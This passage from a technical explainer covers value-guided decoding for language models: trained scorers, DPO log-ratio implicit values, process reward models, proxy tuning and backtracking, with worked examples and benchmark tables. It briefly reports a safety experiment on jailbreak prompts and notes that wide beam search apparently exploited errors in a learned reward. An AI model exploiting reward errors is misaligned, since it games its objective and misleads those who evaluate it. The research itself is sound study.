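The earlier example with tokens A and B shows the effect. At η = 0.25, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.5 in the first round. The guided model nearly always finishes B well, so B's score rises to 0.98 in the second round, above its soft value of 0.83. Guidance then picks B 82% of the time, more than the optimal 72%. Reward minus penalty still rises from 0.69 to 0.73, close to the maximum of 0.74. The target is wrong for the penalised objective, but it does less harm here than the average value.

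In experiments that used the scorers to choose between blocks, the average reward for summaries was 3.2 without guidance, 4.05 with FUDGE and 4.15 with value augmented sampling. Iterative value refinement reached 4.25 after one round and 4.3 after two. The second round helped more in dialogue, where it raised the reward from 2.8 to 3.1, but a third raised it only to 3.15. GPT-4 preferred dialogue responses from iterative value refinement to the unguided model's 77.5% of the time, compared with 64.9% for FUDGE and 72.5% for DPO. By the authors' estimate, training took eight times as much computation as FUDGE and half as much as DPO. The comparison with FUDGE therefore doesn't separate the benefit of guided data from that of more training computation.

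Writing the second round's responses is slow if the value function has to evaluate candidates at every token. Liu, Li and colleagues therefore tried applying it only at every second or fourth token and letting the base model write the tokens in between. They call the interval a block size, although the procedure doesn't choose between sampled blocks. Guidance at every token took 2.7 times as long as guidance at every fourth token on summaries and 4.4 times as long on dialogue. Guidance at every second token took 1.5 and 1.6 times as long as at every fourth, and gave the highest reward across a range of KL divergences. Liu, Li and colleagues settled on every second token for summaries and every fourth for dialogue.

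One safety experiment by Liu, Li and colleagues is a possible exception to the advice to train a scorer on text like the guided model's own. They trained one scorer on Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to jailbreak prompts and another on the responses of an uncensored version. The standard model's share of safe responses rose from 92.9% to 96.1% with the scorer trained on its own responses, and to 97.5% with the other. The difference between the two scorers amounts to fewer than three of the 200 test prompts, so it may be chance. It could also be real, because a model that is already safe 93% of the time gives a scorer few unsafe responses to learn from. Liu, Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the uncensored model's responses are more varied.

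### Two ways to avoid training a value function

A developer who already has a reward model can try to use it directly. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) does this by scoring partial text as though it were complete. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes the greedy version. The program takes the 25 tokens that the base model finds most likely, appends each to the text so far, and runs the reward model on the result. It multiplies each reward by a weight (0.5 or 1 in that paper's tests), adds it to the base model's raw score for the token, and picks the token with the highest total.

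ARGS needs no new training data because it scores partial responses with a reward model trained only on finished ones. The score is neither an average value nor a soft value. An unfinished sentence may score badly just because it is unfinished, even if it is the start of the best response.

Even so, Khanov and colleagues report that ARGS raised average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding, and that GPT-4 rated its responses as better or equal in 64.33% of comparisons. In the block-selection tests by Liu, Li and colleagues, applying the reward model to partial summaries raised the reward from 3.2 to 3.55, well below the reward achieved with any trained value function. Whether this shortcut helps seems to depend on the model and the task, since ARGS made Qwen3-1.7B much less helpful in the comparison by Hu and colleagues.

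The other shortcut is to look ahead by generating a continuation for each candidate token and running the reward model on the completed text, which is the kind of input it was trained to score. The optimal Q-function is usually unavailable, so *Transfer Q-star* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) estimates it by using an already aligned model to write the continuations. The estimate is the expected reward when that model finishes the response. The paper also proves an upper bound on how far the method falls short of the optimum, and provides a parameter that limits how far the method departs from the reference model.

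Look-ahead avoids training a value function but uses extra compute at every token. With ten candidates per step and one full continuation for each, a 256-token response requires generating about 326,000 extra tokens. One continuation also gives a noisy estimate, just as one sampled reward does in FUDGE's training data. A trained scorer can average that noise over many examples, but look-ahead has to generate more continuations at every step to reduce it. Shortening the continuations saves compute but brings back the problem of scoring incomplete responses.

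### Matching only the average score

In February 2026, Hu and colleagues reported a problem with regression on every prefix. They trained scorers with this loss and found that the scores had close to zero variance within each of 200 held-out responses. In the examples they plot, the scores move during the first few tokens and then stay almost flat, so they do little to distinguish one later token from another.

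The loss trains every prefix of a response towards the same number, and they blame it for the flat value estimates. This explanation is only partly right, because the targets are correct on average when the base model writes the responses. The 117,000 training responses instead came from existing datasets, one of which drew on 17 different language models. Flat estimates can also be accurate. Once a response clearly refuses a harmful request, its final reward is largely settled, so an accurate value function would barely change.

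Their alternative, the aggregate value-matching loss, constrains only the average of the scores in a response:

( (1/T) Σ V_θ(s_t) − r(x, y) )².

Individual scores can now differ, but many assignments fit equally well. If a four-token response has a reward of 1, the scores 1, 1, 1, 1 give zero loss, and so do 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 4.

In the example with A and B, many different scores minimise this loss. If A has score a and its completion 1.2 − a, while B has score b and its two completions 2 − b and −b, the averages along the three paths are 0.6, 1 and 0, which equal the rewards. The loss is therefore zero for any a and b, so it can't determine whether to start with A or B. These scores also put B's two completions 2 points apart, although their rewards differ by 1. The true average values don't minimise the loss, because along the successful path through B they are 0.5 and 1, which average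 0.75 instead of the required 1. Regression on every prefix, however, has a single solution, with A at 0.6 and B at 0.5.

In practice, one network has to fit thousands of responses, which narrows the possible solutions, and diagnostics help to show which kind it finds. Held-out responses were damaged in known places, with a nonsense phrase, empty but fluent filler, a repeated sentence or an expression of self-doubt, to check whether the scores dropped there. The drop is measured as the average score of the damaged tokens minus that of the other tokens, divided by the standard deviation of the other tokens' scores. For a nonsense phrase halfway through general chat responses, the Qwen3-1.7B scorer trained with the aggregate loss reached −4.80, against −1.28 with per-prefix regression. For fluent filler, the figures were −2.36 and −1.04. The aggregate scores therefore fall where the text gets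 worse, rather than varying at random.

However, the test does not show that these scores are values, because it favors a brief dip. If damage permanently lowers the expected reward, a correct value function should fall and stay low. If the value drops from 0.8 to 0.4 halfway through and stays there, the undamaged tokens have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so the measure is (0.4 − 0.6)/0.2 = −1. With the same drop three-quarters of the way through, the measure is −1.73. Per-prefix regression scored −1.68 in that case, so its poor results are close to what an accurate value function could produce. The self-doubt test avoids this bias because the damage comes at the very end, and there the gap was smaller, at −3.69 against −2.33.

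The aggregate scores behave more like each token's contribution to the reward than a forecast of the final outcome. They can still be useful for steering, which only requires comparing candidates for the next token. Hu and colleagues tested this by guiding two base models at every token, with 100 prompts per test. A separate reward model scored the responses, with higher scores indicating better responses.

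| Base model and test | No guidance | ARGS | Transfer Q* | Per-prefix regression | Aggregate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful prompts | −6.47 | −3.51 | −4.52 | 12.99 | 16.25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, general instructions | 1.81 | −9.57 | −2.94 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, harmful prompts | −21.17 | −17.34 | −18.38 | −6.37 | −3.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, general instructions | −17.96 | −18.05 | −18.72 | −12.43 | −8.52 |

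Both shortcuts made responses safer but lowered each model's score on general instructions. The trained scorers improved all four results by a wide margin, though they had the advantage of learning from a larger reward model than the shortcuts used.

The aggregate loss beat per-prefix regression in every row, by 2.4 to 3.9 points. This comparison is fairer because both scorers used the same data and reward model, but it doesn't show that the aggregate scorer ranks tokens better. Scores that vary more within a response can also differ more between candidate tokens, which steers generation more strongly at the same λ. Distinguishing better ranking from stronger steering would require results at several guidance strengths, and the table gives only one result per method.

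## How implicit value functions are read from two language models

After tuning a language model with DPO, a developer can score a response prefix using the log-probability ratio between the tuned model and the reference model, without training a separate scorer. DPO compares only complete responses, but Rafailov and colleagues derived it one token at a time and showed why the ratio should also be meaningful for prefixes.

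### From the optimal model to the DPO loss

Their derivation includes the reference model's log-probability in the Q-value:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + η ln π_ref(a | s) + V*(sa).

Here r(s, a) is any reward paid for token a, and V* is the soft value. After the last token V* is zero, because the reward has already been paid. With the reference model inside Q*, the optimal model is an ordinary softmax:

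π*(a | s) = exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/η).

Taking logarithms and replacing Q* with its definition gives

η ln[ π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ] = r(s, a) + V*(sa) − V*(s).

Anyone with the two models can compute the left-hand side. The right-hand side is the token's reward plus the change in soft value. When these terms are added up over a response, every intermediate V* appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

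η ln[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] = r(x, y) − V*(x).

V*(x) is the same for both responses in a preference pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training a model π to make the recorded choices as probable as possible then means minimising

−ln σ( η ln[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − η ln[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] ),

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other one. This is the DPO loss. The original derivation reached the same formula by treating the whole response as a single choice, which gave no account of individual tokens.

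If the reward comes only at the end, stopping the sum at a prefix s leaves

η ln[ π*(s | x) / π_ref(s | x) ] = V_soft(s) − V_soft(x),

where π(s | x) is the probability of the tokens written so far. In the earlier example with tokens A and B, the optimal model at η = 0.25 raises B's probability from 0.5 to 0.716. The ratio gives 0.25 ln(0.716/0.5) ≈ 0.09, which equals B's soft value of 0.83 minus the prompt's 0.74. The good token after B rises from 0.5 to 0.982 and adds another 0.17. The total of 0.26 is the final reward of 1 minus 0.74.

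The ratio therefore estimates the soft value rather than the average value, and only for the η used in tuning. It also measures each prefix relative to its own prompt, so scores are not comparable across prompts. This doesn't matter when choosing between continuations of one prompt.

### Conditions on the identity

The ratio gives the soft value for the intended reward only if the tuned model is the exact optimum of the penalised objective. Real training stops short of that optimum, so the ratio gives the soft value for some other reward, the one for which the tuned model is optimal. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such a reward always exists, because in text generation every set of logits (the raw scores that the softmax turns into probabilities) is the optimal Q-function of exactly one reward function. The practical question is how closely that reward resembles the one the developer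 wanted.

The reward must also be terminal. If some tokens receive reward before the end, the ratio includes the reward the prefix has already collected as well as the change in soft value. This matters little for steering, because the total is what the soft value would be if all reward were postponed to the end.

Finally, the reference in the ratio must be the one used in tuning. Dividing by another model π₀ adds a term, η ln[π_ref(s | x)/π₀(s | x)], which reflects differences between the two untuned models, such as in vocabulary or style. Proxy tuning, which uses the ratio to steer a third model, uses the right reference, but the values still hold only if the reference model finishes the text.

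### Reward shaping and the free constant

Let Φ be any function of prefixes that is zero for finished responses. Adding Φ(sa) − Φ(s) to the reward of every token changes a response's total reward by −Φ(x), which is the same for all responses to the prompt x, so the optimal model stays the same. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this potential-based reward shaping. DPO's token scores have this form, with V* as Φ, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that scores of this kind can represent any reward consistent with the Bradley-Terry model.

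The token scores show where the expected outcome changed, which need not be where a judge deducted a point. Suppose one judge deducts a point at the word where a summary gets a salary wrong, and another deducts it at the end of the summary. Both judges have the same preferences between complete summaries, so training on either judge's preferences produces the same DPO model and the same token scores.

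The next-token distribution also leaves a constant in the logits undetermined, because adding the same number to every logit at one position doesn't change the probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same distribution as 12, 11 and 10, but as Q-values at η = 1 they imply soft values of 2.4 and 12.4 respectively. This ambiguity affects methods that read values from one model's raw logits. Log-probability ratios avoid it because normalising the probabilities removes the constant.

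### Why complete responses can determine prefix values

The DPO loss never scores a prefix on its own. But a language model's probability for a prefix is the sum of its probabilities for all the responses that begin with it, so getting every response right leaves no freedom in the prefixes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, prove a general version. Take any two language models and define the reward of a complete response as

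r_θ(y) = η ln[ π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ].

Then, for every prefix s,

η ln[ π_θ(s | x) / π_ref(s | x) ] = η ln E_ref[ exp(r_θ/η) | s ].

For a whole response, exp(r_θ/η) is the probability ratio π_θ/π_ref, which equals the ratio for the prefix times the ratio for the rest. Averaging the ratio for the rest over the reference model's continuations gives the sum of π_ref · (π_θ/π_ref), which is the sum of π_θ, or 1. The average of exp(r_θ/η) over those continuations is therefore the ratio for the prefix.

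The result is the soft value, which is usually higher than the expected outcome reward, although Yuan and colleagues call it an exact expectation of that reward. The proposition doesn't require an optimal model because r_θ is defined by the model itself. If training makes r_θ match the real reward for every response, up to a constant for each prompt, the prefix values are correct too.

Hu and colleagues' aggregate loss also constrains only the total for each response, and in the A and B example it did not determine the choice between the two tokens. A separate scorer can output any numbers, but a language model's next-token probabilities must sum to 1, so correct ratios for the three possible responses force the model to choose B 72% of the time.

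With finite data, this guarantee disappears. Suppose the dataset compares only two responses, the one through A with reward 0.6 and the successful one through B with reward 1. People prefer the successful one 60% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. The optimal model fits these data perfectly, but so does a model that picks B 83% of the time and leaves the next token at 50-50, so both have the same DPO loss. The second model assigns a credit of 0.13 to B and none to the good continuation, while the correct figures are 0.09 and 0.17.

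Real preference data are sparser still. When a pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores widens, so the size of the scores depends partly on when training stops. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, describe token credit learned this way as "weakly identified". This is true for finite data, but it would not be if the training data covered every response. In practice, what the data leave undetermined depends on how the network generalises from one response to another.

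### Evidence from DPO models

Rafailov and colleagues looked for token-level credit in Pythia 2.8B, a small model they had tuned with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant had asked for $38,000 to $45,000 and received an offer of $38,000. The researchers altered a correct summary so that the offer became 250k and the entry-level position became a management position. Both errors stood out in the token scores, while the scores of the other tokens barely changed, even between the errors. In summaries of two other posts, an invented knee injury and a wrongly mentioned iPhone stood out similarly.

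They describe this evidence as qualitative, and it doesn't control for how unlikely the altered words are. Both models assign an altered word a tiny probability, and the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be large for reasons unrelated to reward. A stronger test would also insert words that are unlikely but correct.

Their second experiment relies on the same algebra. Suppose a program searches for the next few tokens that maximise reward, plus η times the reference log-probability, plus the soft value at the end. By the token formula, this sum equals a constant plus η times the log-probability under the optimal model. Searching for the tuned model's most probable text is therefore equivalent to searching with a value function as a guide. They used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts, extends each one and again keeps the most probable.

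GPT-4 compared the results with the dataset's preferred summaries on 256 held-out prompts. Five beams raised the win rate by 10–15% over a single beam. With more beams, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 is known to rate longer answers higher. Rafailov and colleagues think the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward. The pattern fits their theory but only weakly supports treating the ratio as a value, since beam search uses only the tuned model and can also improve the output of models without preference training.

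The theory also explains a side effect of DPO that had puzzled developers: training often lowers the probability of the preferred responses as well as the rejected ones. Averaged over text from the reference model, the score of a complete response is

E_ref[ η ln(π/π_ref) ] = −η KL(π_ref ‖ π),

which starts at zero and can only become negative. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first, so those responses resemble its own text and their scores tend to fall. In the A and B example, the average final score is the expected reward of 0.55 minus 0.74, or −0.19. A negative implicit score is therefore normal and doesn't by itself indicate a bad response.

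### Training on right and wrong answers

Process reward models score the individual steps of a solution. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts implicit ones in a separate class because they need no step labels. Yuan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 as an alternative that needs less compute than Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by sampling continuations from it. With ten steps and eight continuations per step, Math-Shepherd requires 80 extra continuations for every problem.

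They sampled eight solutions to each of 33,000 maths problems, checked the final answers and tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the results with η = 0.05. One version used DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Another used cross-entropy, treating σ(r_θ) as the probability that the solution is correct, so it could learn from a single solution per problem. The cross-entropy version took about 1/39 of the computation that Math-Shepherd did.

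To test the models, they scored up to 64 sampled solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH. Each solution received the score of its worst step. The table gives the accuracy of the top-scoring solution out of 64. The averages also include tests with 4 and 16 solutions.

| Scoring method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one sampled solution) | 9.6% | 44.6% | 63.2% | – |
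| Math-Shepherd, retrained on the same data | 26.8% | 52.8% | 68.8% | 47.8% |
| Implicit, cross-entropy | 28.0% | 53.0% | 67.2% | 48.4% |
| Implicit, DPO | 28.8% | 57.0% | 72.2% | 50.4% |
| DPO without a reference model | 25.6% | 58.2% | 74.0% | 50.3% |
| Untuned Llama 3.1 8B, log-probability only | 18.4% | 52.2% | 71.0% | 45.8% |

The implicit models rank solutions well, but two results cast doubt on whether they do so by estimating soft values. Leaving the reference model out of both training and scoring hardly changed the average. Yuan and colleagues point out that their proposition still holds if the reference gives every token equal probability. But the value would then describe what happens when random tokens finish the solution, which is useless as a forecast. The untuned Llama's log-probabilities alone also came within about a point of the DPO ratio on the 70B model's solutions.

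Yuan and colleagues also tested how well the tuned models solved problems themselves. An optimal model for a reward that favours correct answers should answer correctly more often than its reference. Instead, accuracy fell from 45.2% before tuning to 25.8% for the DPO model and 28.6% for the cross-entropy model. The tuned models therefore did not meet the optimality condition, but they were still good at ranking solutions that another model had written.

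Yuan and colleagues also argue that implicit values should be more accurate than Math-Shepherd's labels. Those labels record either the share of continuations that succeed, which estimates the average value, or whether any succeed, which corresponds to the soft value as η approaches zero. An implicit value lies between these two, but being between an underestimate and an overestimate doesn't necessarily make it more accurate than both. The bounds also apply to the model's own reward r_θ, which may differ from actual correctness.

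### Labelling every prefix

Gao and colleagues keep the log-ratio but train it directly on prefixes. They divide each prefix's log-ratio by the number of tokens and give every prefix the label of the solution's final answer, as FUDGE does. A margin in the loss pushes the scores for correct and incorrect solutions further apart. They tested the scores on ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating wrong steps in maths solutions. The measure is F1 out of 100, which is high only if a model finds errors in incorrect solutions and does not flag errors in correct ones.

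| Tuned model | DPO | Labels on whole solutions | Labels on every prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 |

Training on every prefix helped much less for choosing between complete solutions, where the average gain over the better of the other two methods was between 0.1 and 1.8 points. Weak identification predicts this difference, because whole-response training constrains the totals but not how they divide among the steps. ProcessBench solutions also have a different format from the training data, so some of the difference may come from how well each method generalises. On the two smallest models, putting extra weight on early prefixes improved error location, and putting it on late ones improved the choice between complete solutions.

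The new score is implicit in form, but its targets are average values, not soft values. However, a log-ratio cannot represent a high probability of success on an easy prompt, because its average over the reference model's text is never above zero. When Gao and colleagues continue training the scorer alongside the language model, they add each prompt's log-odds of success to the score. They do this to handle prompts whose answers are mostly right or mostly wrong, but it also restores the prompt's own value, which the log-ratio leaves out.

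### One model with two prompts

A log-ratio can also come from a single model given two different prompts. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) repeats the search for localised credit this way, comparing Llama 3.1 8B's token probabilities when a profile states that the user prefers mornings with its probabilities when the profile is empty. The largest changes fall on the words related to the preference. This shows a localised response to the prompt, but the comparison involved no reward.

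*Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* sets out when such a ratio does rank tokens by value. Let q₁ be the next-token probabilities among responses that will succeed and q₀ those among responses that will fail. By Bayes' rule,

ln[ q₁(a | s) / q₀(a | s) ] = logit P(success | sa) − logit P(success | s),

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)). The ratio is the change in the log-odds of success, so it ranks tokens correctly. A model that reads a helpful hint in one prompt and a misleading hint in the other produces a ratio of the same form, but nothing ensures that its probabilities match q₁ and q₀.

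On problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the average token score from gpt-oss-20b separated correct from incorrect solutions about as well as chance, with an area under the curve of 0.505 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation). On biology questions, where Qwen3-8B saw the correct answer as its hint, the area was between 0.81 and 0.92. The form of the ratio therefore doesn't guarantee that the score will separate correct from incorrect solutions. The model, the subject and the kind of hint all changed between the two tests, so it is unclear which of them caused the difference.

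### Values in the logits of supervised models

Several papers from 2025 extend the argument to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses without preference data. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises one such result, which is that if the examples are close to optimal, the logits are the optimal Q-function for a reward that explains them. Subtracting the soft value at the next position from the token's logit inverts the soft Bellman equation and gives that reward. *LC-ERD* (2026) applies the idea to pre-training and describes the recovered reward as a measure of the data's logical consistency. That description goes too far, because next-token training favours text that is common in the data, whether or not it is logical.

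The free constant is another obstacle. Training on examples depends only on probabilities, so adding a constant to all the logits at one position doesn't affect it, but such a shift at the next position changes the recovered reward by the same amount. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, include this constant in their theorem and assume that it varies less between prefixes than the value does. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 3 on four separate parts of a dataset, added two other chat models, and used each model's logits to rank steps in solutions to MATH problems. The rankings were positively correlated for every pair of models and almost identical among the four fine-tuned ones.

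Wang and colleagues call this indirect evidence. The four models started from the same weights and could have inherited the same arbitrary constants. Their agreement also doesn't show that the highly ranked steps were more likely to lead to correct answers, which a comparison with sampled continuations could have tested.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) avoid the constant by comparing two checkpoints from the same fine-tuning run. A token's reward is its log-probability under the final model minus its log-probability under the model halfway through training. In one example problem, an hourly worker earns 1.2 times the normal rate for overtime. When they changed 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct solution, the reward dropped at the wrong digit. Like the job-offer summary, this example is a single altered text.

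They also trained four models further on these rewards, and GPT-4o preferred the resulting models' responses to those of the original fine-tuned models in 55% to 67% of comparisons across three benchmarks. Without the halfway checkpoint, the win rate fell to between 40% and 51%, partly because a sum of raw log-probabilities favours short responses. Adding back the soft values computed from the logits lowered the win rate by 2 to 9 points. In theory those values should not change the average training update, so the drop probably comes from noise in them.

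## Guiding generation token by token

Token-level guidance adjusts the base model's next-token probabilities before sampling each token. The adjustment can come from an explicit scorer or a pair of language models, which differ in how they produce it and how much compute they need.

### One step with each kind of value function

With an explicit scorer V_θ, a step runs as follows:

1. The base model reads the prefix s and outputs its next-token probabilities.
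2. The program keeps the k most likely tokens and appends each one to the prefix.
3. The scorer rates the k longer prefixes.
4. The program adds λ times the score to each candidate's log-probability, rescales the results into probabilities and draws a token.

In symbols,

ln π(a | s) = ln π_base(a | s) + λ · V_θ(sa) − ln Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Because of Z, only differences between candidates matter. Hu and colleagues use k = 10 and λ = 1, so a token outside the base model's top ten has no chance, however valuable it would be.

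An implicit value function needs no candidates to be appended. The tuned model and its reference each read the prefix once and output probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and the program multiplies the base model's probabilities by their ratio:

π(a | s) ∝ π_base(a | s) · [ π_tuned(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ]^α.

The implicit value is η times a log-ratio, so multiplying it by λ gives the exponent α = λη. The ratio for the text already written is the same for every candidate, so it cancels.

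Emulated fine-tuning and proxy tuning both use this rule with α = 1, typically with a small tuned model and its untuned version steering a larger untuned model. Emulated fine-tuning works with log-probabilities, while proxy tuning adds the difference between the small models' logits to the large model's logits. The two are equivalent because normalizing the probabilities cancels any constant added to all the logits.

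As an example, suppose a prompt asks for something harmful and the base model's likeliest first words are "Sure", "I" and "That".

| | "Sure" | "I" | "That" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Explicit score | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After explicit guidance, λ = 1 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Small untuned model | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Small tuned model | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Ratio of tuned to untuned | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
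| After implicit guidance, α = 1 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.19 |

"That" gets the same boost as "I", although its probability rose by only 5 points, compared with 25 for "I". For very rare tokens, a tiny error in either small model can produce a large ratio, which is a reason to restrict implicit guidance to the base model's more likely tokens too.

### When implicit guidance only reproduces the tuned model

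If the base model is also the reference model and the guidance strength α is 1, then π_base and π_ref cancel, leaving π_tuned, which could be sampled directly without running the base model. Implicit guidance can therefore give a different result from sampling the tuned model only if the base model differs from the reference model or α is not 1.

With the same base model and another strength, the rule becomes π_ref^(1−α) · π_tuned^α. Values of α between 0 and 1 give a compromise between the two models, and values above 1 exaggerate what tuning changed. A developer can therefore try several strengths without tuning again. This only approximates the effect of changing η, because the rule is applied token by token. An exponent of 2 would give exactly the optimum for half the penalty if it were applied to complete responses.

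In the earlier example with tokens A and B, the optimal model at η = 0.25 picks B 72% of the time. Doubling the exponent raises this to 86%, but the true optimum at η = 0.125 is 92%. Halving the exponent lowers the original 72% to 61%, but the true optimum at η = 0.5 is 56%. These errors arise because the ratio contains the soft value for only one η.

### A small pair steering a larger model

With a different base model, the ratio still contains the soft value of a prefix as if the small reference model would write the rest, even though the large model will write it.

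Suppose that after B, the small reference model writes the good token half the time, as before, but the large model writes it only 1% of the time. Both models choose between A and B evenly. The small pair still steers the large model towards B, which it now picks 72% of the time. Guidance then raises the large model's chance of writing the good token after B from 1% to 36%, so most responses with B fail. The expected reward is 0.43, compared with 0.31 without guidance. Guidance with the exact soft value for the large model would pick B only 12% of the time and achieve an expected reward of 0.57.

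The opposite mismatch causes a smaller error in this example. If the large model almost always writes the good token after B, the exact rule picks B 83% of the time and the small pair picks it 72% of the time. This case may be more common, since larger models are usually more capable. The small pair then undervalues approaches that only the large model can complete.

The mismatch comes entirely from choosing one token at a time. For a complete response, the small pair's ratio depends only on the reward and a constant for the prompt, so multiplying the large model's probability for each complete response by this ratio would give exactly the right distribution. Token-by-token guidance is also exact at the last token. The further a choice is from the end, the more it depends on a forecast of how the small model, rather than the large one, would finish the text.

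An explicit scorer has the same problem if another model wrote its training responses. Hu and colleagues still report strong results when a 4-billion-parameter scorer guides 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, so the mismatch can be tolerable.

### Shared vocabularies and the cost of each token

Implicit guidance combines the probabilities of three models token by token, so all three must use the same vocabulary. If the base model treats "unsafe" as one token and the small pair splits it into "un" and "safe", the pair provides no single ratio for that token. An explicit scorer can avoid this by converting the text to its own tokens, although a candidate that ends mid-word may then be unusual input for the scorer.

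*To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) presents a related method that averages two models' next-token probabilities. It works around the problem by using only tokens that both models have. Among the tokens compared, the overlap between model families averaged about 50% or more, and the remaining tokens are not compared directly.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. An explicit scorer that outputs one number per prefix has to evaluate every candidate. Hu and colleagues estimate that this adds about ten times the computation of a normal forward pass (one run of the network) when k = 10 and the scorer is as large as the base model. The candidates can run in parallel, so the delay may be smaller than the added computation suggests. A smaller scorer or a smaller k reduces the computation, as would a scorer with a separate output for every token in the vocabulary.

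An implicit value function needs two extra forward passes per token, one through each model in a pair, regardless of the number of candidates. If each of these models is a tenth of the base model's size, the extra passes add roughly 20% to the computation. If both are the same size as the base model, the computation triples. The pair also takes up memory for two extra models, compared with one for an explicit scorer.

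### How small errors add up

Token-level guidance is attractive mainly because it can find responses that the base model would almost never write. Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that writes the letters a, b and c at random, each with probability 1/3. A response scores 1 if it contains no c and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 letters, sampling complete responses until one succeeds would take about 10¹⁷⁶ attempts. Guidance with exact values avoids c at every step, so it succeeds on the first attempt.

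Their rule multiplies each token's reference probability by a weight for the prefix that includes that token. For the KL-penalised objective, this weight is exp(V_soft/η). When the goal is to sample from the correct responses, as it is here, the weight is the chance of success. Its exact value is (2/3) to the power of the number of letters left to write, or zero if the text already contains a c. The weight is the same after a as after b, so guidance should pick each with probability 1/2.

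Now suppose the estimated weight is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a, and exact otherwise. Guidance then picks a with probability

1.1 / (1.1 + 1) ≈ 52.4%.

This skew is hard to notice in one letter. Over 1,000 letters, it produces an average of 524 a's instead of 500, with a standard deviation of about 16. From one response of that length, an observer could tell the skewed model from the exact one about 77% of the time. With 10,000 letters, the observer would almost always be right.

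Every estimate is still within 10% of the truth, even for complete responses. If the program used the same estimates to reweight complete responses, those ending in a would be 1.1 times as common as those ending in b, when the two should be equally common, and nothing else would change. Token-level guidance instead gives the bonus again at every a, even though the bonus from the previous step has already raised the probability of the text so far, so a response with 524 a's receives it 524 times.

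The reward is unaffected in this example, because every response still avoids c. But guidance loses fidelity to the intended distribution, and with it some variety. This loss can also lower the KL-penalised objective. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every estimated weight is within a factor κ of the truth, the shortfall in that objective is at most 2Hη ln κ, where H is the number of tokens. They adapt the three-letter example to show that a loss proportional to H can occur.

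In their other example, which has no bias towards a particular token, the model writes zeros and ones at random, the reward is the share of ones, and η = 1/H. The optimal model writes a 1 about 73% of the time. If the scorer lags by one token, its score for a prefix is the correct score for the prefix without its last token. The estimated weight is never wrong by more than a factor of 2, but both candidates receive the same score, so guidance has no effect. The model keeps writing ones half the time, and the penalised objective stays at 0.50 when it could be 0.62.

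Such delays are plausible in real text. A line of code or a step of algebra may have a flaw that is easy to recognise only once it is complete. By then, guidance that can only add tokens cannot use the information.

### Backtracking as a remedy

Rohatgi and colleagues address both failures by letting generation delete tokens. Their algorithm, VGB, treats all possible prefixes as a tree and takes a random walk on it. From a prefix s, it can do one of two things:

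- append token a, with a weight equal to a's reference probability times the estimated weight of sa;
- delete the last token, with a weight equal to the estimated weight of s.

In the delayed example, VGB deletes a 1 about 41% of the time and a 0 about 65% of the time. VGB can use the late score to help decide whether to keep a token, even though the score comes too late to help choose it.

The walk also corrects the repeated bonus. In the long run, how often it visits a complete response depends only on that response's reference probability and final weight. The intermediate estimates affect how quickly the walk reaches these long-run frequencies. If the final weights come from the true reward, the distribution of complete responses approaches the exact target even though the intermediate estimates remain wrong.

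The walk is slow because, with exact values, the weight for deleting a token equals the total weight for appending one, so it goes back as often as it goes forward. It needs about H² steps to get H tokens deep, or a million steps for a 1,000-token response. The proved running time is of order H³ because the walk has to end on a complete response, but a modified version reduces this to about H². In practice, the walk is stopped at the first complete response, which saves time but can bias the result.

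One test of VGB used bracket sequences. A small transformer, trained mostly on square brackets, had to complete a sequence that began with 16 round brackets. Each method produced 3,000 completions using the same trained value function, without access to the true reward.

| Method | Correct | Distinct correct completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Token-level guidance | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
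| Highest-valued of 8 sampled tokens | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

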